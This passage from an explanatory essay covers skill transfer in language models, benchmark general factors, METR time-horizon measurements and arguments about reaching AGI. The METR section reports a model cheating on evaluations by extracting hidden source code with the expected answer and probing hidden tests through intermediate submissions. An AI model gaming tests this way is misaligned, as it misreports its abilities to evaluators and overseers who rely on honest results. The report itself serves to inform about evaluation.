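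Reed and colleagues also tested transfer directly by holding back four tasks from training. They then gave the trained network a few demonstrations of each task and compared it with an untrained network given the same demonstrations. Earlier training on other control tasks helped the network swing up a pole on a cart and assemble parts with a simulated robot. It did not help with the Atari game Boxing, possibly because Atari games look so different from one another. Training on only text and images did not help with the cart or the robot.

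### GPT-3

GPT-3 could do a much wider range of tasks with much simpler training. Brown and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) trained it only to predict text, then gave it prompts containing a few worked examples of a task followed by a new question. The examples did not change the network's parameters, so whatever it learned from them lasted only as long as the prompt.

Given examples of addition, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit sums right, about 80% of three-digit sums, 25% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums. The next largest version, with 13 billion adjustable numbers instead of 175 billion, got only about half of the two-digit sums right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. But it evidently hadn't learned the method children learn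 at school, because that method works for numbers of any length.

GPT-3 also failed at some tasks that look easy. When Brown and colleagues asked it whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than guessing.

GPT-3 could do arithmetic and translate without separate training for either. Its training text contained plenty of arithmetic, and about 7% of the words were in languages other than English, so the text also included many examples of translation. The common claim that GPT-3 could do tasks it had never trained for is therefore not strictly true. GPT-3 is good evidence that training on one very broad task can produce many skills at once, but it doesn't show that improving one of those skills improves the others. Testing that requires a different experiment.

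### Training a model only on mathematics

Companies now train language models heavily on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether this makes the models better at anything else. They examined more than 20 models that anyone can download and found that, in most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. The best predictor of transfer was the training method. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over much more than gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

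The models also differed in size and data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, while another generated its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
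|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
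| Recognising false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test. The copy trained by imitation improved on the mathematics, science and planning tests but got worse on the other six.

Huan and colleagues think the reason is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. It strengthens answers the model can already produce, while imitation pulls it toward another model's way of writing. When they compared each copy with the original, the one trained by imitation had shifted further in both its internal activity and its choice of words. Reinforcement learning mainly promoted logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also promoted many words unrelated to the task.

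The paper's transfer index is the average percentage gain on other tests divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For the copy that learned by reinforcement, the index was about 80% on the other reasoning tests and 29% on the tests that need little reasoning. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a test with a very low starting score can dominate an average of percentage gains. The planning score rose to six times its original value, and without that test the 80% would fall to about 15%. Without the conversation test, the 29% would fall to about 5%.

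The low starting scores may also have had little to do with ability. When other researchers gave the same base model the same planning test a year later, it scored 54.3 instead of 10.7. A model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may be able to solve a problem but not give the answer in the form the scoring program requires. Learning to use that form is useful, but it isn't what people mean when they say that learning mathematics improves general intelligence.

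### Later experiments

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) got 54.3 in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They reused the mathematics problems from the earlier experiment and trained two base models with reinforcement learning, the same Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
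| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Recognising false statements (HaluEval) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

The same training often had opposite effects on the two models. Qwen improved at planning and got worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse. Qwen also got worse at following instructions and recognising false statements, both of which had improved slightly in Huan and colleagues' experiment. The later study therefore confirms that training on mathematics can help with other tasks, but contradicts the impression that reinforcement learning helps with nearly all of them.

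Cheng and colleagues also added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training. Qwen's score on a set of programming contests rose to 30.2, compared with 23.6 after training on mathematics alone. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 33.1 to 46.2, so the programming problems seem to have helped with mathematics too. But its score for following instructions fell further, to 56.7.

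Smaller studies also found mixed results. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. All four kinds of training improved its mathematics, but to improve at logic or puzzles it mostly needed training on those tasks. Mathematics training raised the logic score only from 2.1% to 5.9%, although it raised the puzzle score more, from 21.3% to 30.3%. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Practice on mathematics helped them choose between programs, but practice on programs did little for mathematics. One suggested reason is that tests can pass a faulty program or reject a correct one, which makes the training signal for programs less reliable.

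*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or slightly improved two small models' scores in general reasoning and programming. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning damages other skills less than training by imitation does, but that gains outside mathematics remain limited.

These experiments show that skills do transfer between tasks, but unevenly, and usually most between similar subjects. All of the experiments used fairly small models. The two whose scores are in the tables used models with at most 14 billion parameters and trained them for at most a few hundred steps. Leading companies train much larger models for longer on a far wider mixture of tasks. We would need a similar experiment on a model like GPT-6 Astra to learn how much of its breadth comes from transfer and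 how much from direct practice.

### New abilities or better choices?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might just make the model choose the right method more often from those it already has. Cheng and colleagues investigated this by letting each model try the same problem up to 1,024 times. If training had only improved the model's choices, the original model should catch up with the trained one when it gets enough attempts.

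On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 90% of them at least once and the trained model solved 83%, a difference of only two problems. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original rarely solved, training raised the share of puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

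The researchers also used a language model to sort solutions by their main idea, such as simplifying a formula or searching through every case. In 16 attempts at a question, the original model used 3.24 approaches on average and the trained model used 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions took an approach that the original hadn't used in its 16 attempts. Some of these approaches may have been new, but the original might also have found them with more attempts.

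Cheng and colleagues explain both transfer and forgetting with a simple mathematical model, in which an AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose an AI facing a new kind of problem picks algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 40% and guesswork 10%, and only search works. If its training problems reward algebra and search equally, training will in the long run eliminate guesswork. The AI will then pick search 40 ÷ (50 + 40), or 44%, of the time, so it will do better on the new problems without having practised them. If the training problems reward only algebra, the AI will stop using search and fail the new problems every time.

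This explains how transfer can happen without any new ability, and why the same mathematics problems could help one model and harm another, depending on which strategies each model already tends to use. But it assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't rule out that longer training adds new ones.

### One factor behind many scores

Across finished models, those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Some people take this as a sign that AI has something like *g*, the general factor in human intelligence.

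Researchers can look for such a factor with factor analysis, the technique behind the CHC theory of human abilities. It starts with the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. In a close relative called principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If there are n tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

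(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

so with four tests and a correlation of 0.6, one number accounts for 70% of the differences between models. With no correlation at all it would still account for 25%.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied factor analysis to 591 models and 12 tests of abilities such as reasoning, reading and mathematics. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of people. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, though with diminishing returns. They warn that the 66% figure may be too high because the tests were rather similar. People also tire and lose concentration during a long series of tests, which makes their scores less consistent.

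Later studies report even larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component accounted for 90%, but across only 19 models and five benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, a programming test, had a correlation of just 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test that was not among the five. With different tests, the first component's share could therefore have been much smaller. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests.

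Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses this pattern to build a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from results on 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch works out which of two benchmarks is harder from the models tested on both. A model gets a higher score if it does well on harder benchmarks. Epoch can therefore compare an old model that could barely attempt today's tests with a new one that gets everything right on the old tests.

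Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a second component besides the main one, though it is only just distinguishable from chance. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but bad at vision and, apparently, at mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models fitted this description. If the pattern is real, two models with the same overall score can still be good at different things, probably because their developers had different priorities.

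### Why the scores rise together

A strong general factor does not show that training one skill improved another. For example, a company could sell a product made of two separate programs, one for translation and one for algebra, and give both more data and computing power every year. Scores on both tasks would probably rise together, even though training one program did nothing to improve the other.

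| Version | Translation | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% |
| Second | 60% | 50% |
| Third | 80% | 70% |

The correlation between the two scores is 1, and a single factor explains all the variation between versions. But the translation program and the algebra program aren't connected, so nothing the first learned could have helped the second.

Scores on different tasks can rise together because of a shared cause, just as children with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age. Newer language models are usually larger and trained on more and better text and more kinds of task, all of which raises many scores at once. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when a comparison spans many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

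Comparing models from the same month would remove some of this problem, but a richer company can still afford to train its model better at everything. Experiments like those of Huan and colleagues are more informative about transfer because they start from the same model and change only the training. The general factor is still useful for prediction. If a new model does well on five benchmarks, it will probably do well on a sixth of a similar kind, whatever the reason. The factor is much less useful for predicting performance on tasks unlike any of the benchmarks, such as looking after a patient for a week.

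### Measuring ability in hours of human work

The nonprofit METR compares models by how long a task they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to its successes and failures.

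A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks that the agents complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately.

The curve has the formula

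chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR originally put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, also quotes. These two figures make b about 0.8. The formula then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a 27% chance on an eight-hour task. For 90% reliability, a task could take a person only about nine minutes.

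Extending the curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Most employers would want a worker who succeeds more than half the time, so the 50% horizon greatly overstates the length of task they could rely on a model to do.

A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If a manager can work out which tasks the model always completes, it is more useful than its average suggests.

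### Different horizons for different work

METR's main set of tasks consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to other subjects and found that time horizons grew similarly but differed greatly in length. Models had horizons of around an hour or more in programming, science questions and mathematics contests, but in a preliminary comparison, their horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were about a hundred times shorter. Models have improved a lot at using computers since then, so that figure is out of date.

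METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its own tasks are neater than most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check. A two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer, who has none of a regular employee's background knowledge. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

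OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. All three kinds of work involve computers and AI, so agents can be much better at one task than at a closely related one.

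The writer Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart is badly misleading about both current abilities and future growth. He is right that people shouldn't use time horizons measured on tidy tasks to predict success at ordinary jobs, but METR also warns against this. OpenAI's figures are not a neutral replacement for the chart, because they are the company's own estimates for its own work.

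### Why METR can't measure the strongest models well

A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months, or 196 days by METR's calculation (2026), and it may have started doubling faster in 2024. The test tasks, which ranged from one second to 16 hours, were soon too short to measure the models' limits.

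In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, for which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She soon thought this was too low, but she does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and, for many of them, only a guess at how long a person would need.

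Suppose METR has eight tasks that each take a person 16 hours. If success declines with task length as it did for GPT-5, a model with a 30-hour horizon should complete about five of them, and a model with a 60-hour horizon about six. One lucky success could therefore double the estimate. If a model completed all eight, almost any long horizon would fit the result. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) suggested in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

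Cheating is another problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures might underestimate what the model could have done without cheating, but counting them as successes would credit it with work it didn't do.

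METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

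No program can check whether a test is worth running or an argument is any good, so developers can't easily use rewards to train models to make these judgements. Models have to learn to make them in other ways, including transfer from the subjects they can practise. METR's results suggest that models with great skill at programming have not yet developed comparable judgement, though the results cover only two kinds of task, a small sample of the work that depends on judgement.

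## Can today's methods get from narrow skills to general intelligence?

The models METR tested were much better at programming than at judgement. Developers might close such gaps by training larger models on more kinds of task, or they might need methods that nobody has invented yet. Test results alone can't settle which is true, because optimists and sceptics accept most of the same results but disagree about what follows from them, so it helps to write out each argument as premises and a conclusion.

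### The first-step fallacy

People who treat every new success as progress toward AGI are usually reasoning like this:

1. A machine can now do something that seemed to require intelligence.
2. Every such success lies on one continuous path that ends in general intelligence.
3. Therefore, general intelligence is now closer.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, denied that there was one continuous path from narrow skills to general intelligence. He called belief in such a path the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

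*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gave examples of people still treating advances in narrow AI as steps toward general intelligence. Admirers called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence". Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thought the main obstacle on this supposed path was common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing. She also warned that neural networks often learn shortcuts, patterns that give the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays may learn to recognise which hospital took the picture, because some hospitals have more pneumonia patients.

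Deep Blue fits Mitchell's argument well, because its chess chips did not lead to anything more general. GPT-3 fits less well, because OpenAI's later models grew out of the same line of work and can now operate a computer and learn unfamiliar games. GPT-3 does look like a step toward broader systems, whether or not the path reaches AGI. Mitchell also listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, but ChatGPT appeared the following year.

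This progress is a good reason to be less pessimistic than Dreyfus was, but it doesn't make the original argument valid. In 1926 Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres, lower than many monkeys climb, yet rockets of the same basic kind later took people to the moon. To tell which of the two could lead there, an observer would have had to look at how each one gained height and whether that method would keep working, rather than compare the heights.

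*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent results on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify assuming that a system has broad abilities, and that failing at something obvious does not rule them out. Anyone who expects today's methods to lead to general intelligence needs to explain why a method that works on some tasks should work on very different ones.

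### Why language might be special

Blaise Agüera y Arcas has such an explanation. In 2015 his team at Google began working on the models that suggest the next word on Android phones. His argument, from a book that Antikythera has published online, goes roughly as follows:

1. Any task that a person can do at a keyboard can be restated as predicting the next words of a text.
2. A model can predict such text well only if it has the abilities that those tasks require.
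3. Large models trained on enough text learn to predict it well.
4. Therefore, such models acquire the abilities for all keyboard tasks.

In one of his examples, the model has to finish the sentence "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is". This requires knowing the mountain's height and a penny's thickness, then dividing the first by the second to get about 3.9 million. In another, Jen's dog has died and she hasn't gone outside for days, so her friends decide to do something. A sensible ending depends on what her friends think she is feeling.

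For years Agüera y Arcas accepted that perfect prediction would require general intelligence, but didn't believe that training a predictor would produce it. He writes that this seemed as naive as trying to reach the moon by climbing a tall enough tree, a comparison very close to Stuart Dreyfus's. He changed his mind in 2021, when Google's LaMDA, a large next-word predictor, could carry on an interesting conversation and do a wide range of language tasks.

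The weakest part of his argument is the word "well". Most words are easy to predict, and a few lines of code that count which words follow which can complete "Humpty" or "Once upon a". Suppose 95% of the words in a text are easy and 5% require understanding. A model that predicts all the easy words and none of the hard ones scores 95%, and learning to predict half the hard ones raises its score only to 97.5%. Training rewards that improvement, but a model can be an excellent predictor on average and still fail at the things people most want it to do.

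Gary Marcus made a different objection when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, he pointed out that inventions often turn out to have other uses. Graphics chips were for video games before people used them to train neural networks, and that doesn't make the chips AGI. He is right that being useful for a second purpose isn't the same as being general. But graphics chips needed new software to train neural networks, whereas a user can give a language model a new task just by describing it, which is much closer to what "general" means.

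Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion covers only work at a keyboard, meaning whatever people could do from home on a laptop during the pandemic. Agüera y Arcas admits that leaving out tasks like walking the dog and folding laundry is an enormous caveat. The argument could therefore show that today's methods can reach AGI as Morris and colleagues define it, without physical tasks, but not that they can produce a machine that passes Nilsson's employment test.

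### Brockman's bet on text models

OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in April 2026 that the long debate over how far text models could go now had a clear answer: "it is going to go to AGI." He was speaking to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, just after OpenAI had dropped video generation to save computing power for its GPT models. He mentioned a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and got a solution from OpenAI's model in 12 hours. He also said that much better models were coming that year, and that the same basic technology could handle speech and images.

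Brockman argues that text models have kept improving and will continue to do so until they reach AGI. This is the first-step fallacy unless more training of the same kind can close the remaining gaps. On those gaps, he said OpenAI is extending the reward-based training it uses for mathematics and programming to less clear-cut work, by having an AI grade the results against a written list of criteria. He admitted that a poem is much harder to grade.

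This might work, but a model trained this way learns to satisfy the grader, and a grader with poor judgement will reward poor work. The weak judgement that METR found in November suggests that developers have not yet solved this problem.

Brockman's idea of AGI is also fairly modest. He expects it to remain jagged but to manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, and he said OpenAI was 70–80% of the way there. When Kantrowitz asked whether the company might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and said that one has to make a bet. The company he runs has already made this bet, so his confidence is weak evidence that the bet will succeed.

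### Learning that lasts after training

Critics of today's methods usually name an ability they think general intelligence requires and argue that these methods can't provide it. But the ability might be unnecessary, today's methods might be able to provide it, or developers might find something else that does the same job.

Lasting learning is probably the best-known candidate for what today's methods lack. Training sets a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and developers normally leave them fixed afterwards. This leaves the model's store of knowledge frozen, as Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* puts it. Conversations don't change the weights, so without some kind of external memory, the model loses what a person typed once the conversation ends. This is why GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

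Developers could keep training the model, but changing the weights to store something new can damage what they already store, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Models also learn little from a few new documents. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a small model on short passages, then asked it questions without showing it the passages again. Training on the passages raised its score only from 32.7% to 33.5%. The score reached 47% when the model first rewrote the passages in its own words, having practised writing versions it could learn from. But as it learned from more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

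Brockman replies that a model can write things down instead. He told Stratechery that keeping notes with shorter inputs goes "unreasonably far", though two years earlier people would have said models needed extremely long inputs. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support his view. The model did far better when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, so text can carry what a model learns from one move to the next without changing its weights.

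Notes work best for things that people can put into words, such as a client's preferences or which supplier tends to deliver late. They work less well for skills that people can't explain. An experienced radiologist may recognise a tumour immediately but be unable to write instructions that would let a beginner do the same. A note is also useless if the model doesn't look it up at the right moment.

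Developers can partly make up for this by releasing a newly trained model every few months. This helps with knowledge that many users need, but not with what one hospital or law firm has learned about its own work. It therefore seems too strong to claim either that AGI requires weights that keep changing or that notes can replace them completely.

### Learning from little data

Joscha Bach's complaint that today's models need too much data is partly about how they learn. Training changes the weights only slightly after each example, so a model needs many examples. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion word fragments. A child has usually heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13, so the model had roughly 100,000 times as much language to learn from.

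However, a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped the brain. A language model starts with random weights, so its training has to provide what a person gets from both evolution and childhood. Once trained, it may learn quickly, as GPT-3 did from examples in its prompt and Astra did in ARC Prize's games. If models can do this in general, Bach's complaint is about what it takes to build the system, not what the system can do.

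His standard is also higher than most definitions of AGI. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard, so a machine could fail it and still have human-level intelligence.

The complaint matters more in subjects with little data. A rare disease may have only 50 recorded cases, and nobody can produce another million for a model to train on. An experienced doctor might learn something useful from those 50 by relating them to other diseases she knows. A model that couldn't do this would have a serious weakness, however well it learned from the internet. Researchers could test this by giving models and specialists the same few cases of something neither has seen.

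### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a good world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of the system's own actions. A robot with such a model could work out, without trying it, that pulling a tablecloth will bring the plates down. He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about such things because they rarely need to write it down.

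Yann LeCun often compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the child's eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the total is about 115 trillion bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large model. The comparison shows how much data a child gets without reading, but not that the child needs it. Children who are blind from birth get no visual data and still develop general intelligence.

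LeCun's alternative is to train a network on video and have it predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, so it doesn't have to guess how each leaf on a tree will move. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which he worked on before he left the company, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of robots. It could then control robot arms to pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories it had not trained in. This is promising, but these tasks are much simpler than tidying a kitchen.

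Two experiments point in different directions on whether models that predict sequences can develop a world model of their own. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predicted moves changed to match. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the turns taken by taxis in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

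Prediction can therefore produce a real internal model, but good predictions don't guarantee a correct one. A city is much messier than Othello, which has simple rules and a board of 64 squares, and the physical world is messier still.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that text models had settled the question of whether they could have "a real conception of how the world operates". But OpenAI kept working on its video model, Sora, for use in robotics, and he described Sora as a different branch of technology from the GPT models, so the company was evidently not relying on text models alone for physical work. How much an understanding of the physical world matters for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. A system that poorly understands how objects behave might still do most office work, but it would be dangerous to use for nursing.

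### Joining many narrow systems

If no single system can do everything, developers might combine many that each do one thing well. The argument is simple:

1. For every task that people can do, developers can build a specialised system.
2. They can connect these systems so that each task goes to the right one.
3. Therefore, a large enough collection would have general intelligence.

In 1988, Hans Moravec hoped that joining work on perception and movement to work on reasoning would lead to general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad replied in 1990 that this hope was "hopelessly modular". In his view, a reasoning program manipulates symbols that are defined only by other symbols, like someone learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. He thought the symbols would have meaning only if researchers built them up from the senses from the start.

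Later robots don't fully support either Moravec or Harnad. For RT-2 (2023), Google DeepMind took a network already trained on text and images and trained it further on the movements of a robot arm. RT-2 succeeded at 62% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Moravec was right that reasoning and movement could be combined, but DeepMind trained one network on both instead of connecting two finished systems. Contrary to what Harnad expected, the network learned from language and pictures before it learned movement. Harnad was mainly concerned with meaning, though, and might deny that picking up the right toy shows that a robot understands the word for it.

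Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a broader version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task such as translating or designing a circuit. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could respond to an unfamiliar task by building a system for it. The collection as a whole could do anything a machine with general intelligence could, even though no single machine in it would have general intelligence.

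*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human intelligence is itself mostly brittle expertise in separate subjects, so a machine made of millions of specialised modules should also count as generally intelligent. The paper is a reply to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who warned that "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" would not be genuine progress toward intelligence.

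There is some evidence that human expertise is narrow. In a 1973 experiment, a chess master who glanced at a position from a real game could rebuild most of it from memory, but he did no better than a beginner when the pieces were placed at random. Still, the master could presumably learn to drive or run a shop. Unlike a fixed set of modules, people can usually begin to acquire expertise they lack.

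Drexler's service for building new services would solve that problem, but it would have to be very general itself. So would whatever connects the modules. Suppose a family asks such a collection to move their restaurant to another country. The connecting system has to identify the need for visas, leases, suppliers and schools, send each part to the right module, and detect that the cheapest lease starts before the visas are likely to arrive. Doing this for any request is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, so assuming that developers can connect the systems means assuming much of the argument's conclusion.

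Language models now do much of this coordination. As Musser notes, they can use other programs to make up for their weaknesses, such as a calculator for long multiplication. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, think it is more useful to ask which combination of models, tools and institutions could produce general intelligence than which model is the smartest. That seems right, but a combination built around a language model still depends on a general model, so it is not really an alternative to one.

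### Automating AI research

Another indirect route needs only one narrow skill, which is AI research itself:

1. AI becomes very good at the work of improving AI.
2. Each improved AI is better at this work than the last, so progress speeds up.
3. Therefore, AI eventually gains whatever abilities it still lacks, including general intelligence.

The mathematician I. J. Good made a version of this argument in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Some data now support the argument, though most come from the companies themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports on a June 2026 paper in which Anthropic says each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview increased productivity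 about fourfold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI research is going. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as many discoveries, and people still have to check the code. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company calls an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the other parts allow. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the whole job would be only twice as fast.

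People are also bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by the nonprofit METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, but people may still make the same mistake. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reviews a risk report by Anthropic, mentions METR's own research on how difficult it is to get accurate answers from surveys about how much AI helps people.

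According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, people stay in charge while AI makes them far more productive, or AI completely takes over its own improvement. The company believes it is on the second path.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

The most careful attempt to answer this is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. In their model, this happens if

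return to research × help from AI × effect of better algorithms > 1

and they estimate the three terms as follows:

- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, triples each year. They assume that research effort does too, so this term is 1.
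- The help from AI is how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- The effect of better algorithms is how much they raise the ECI. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points, so this term is 6.5.

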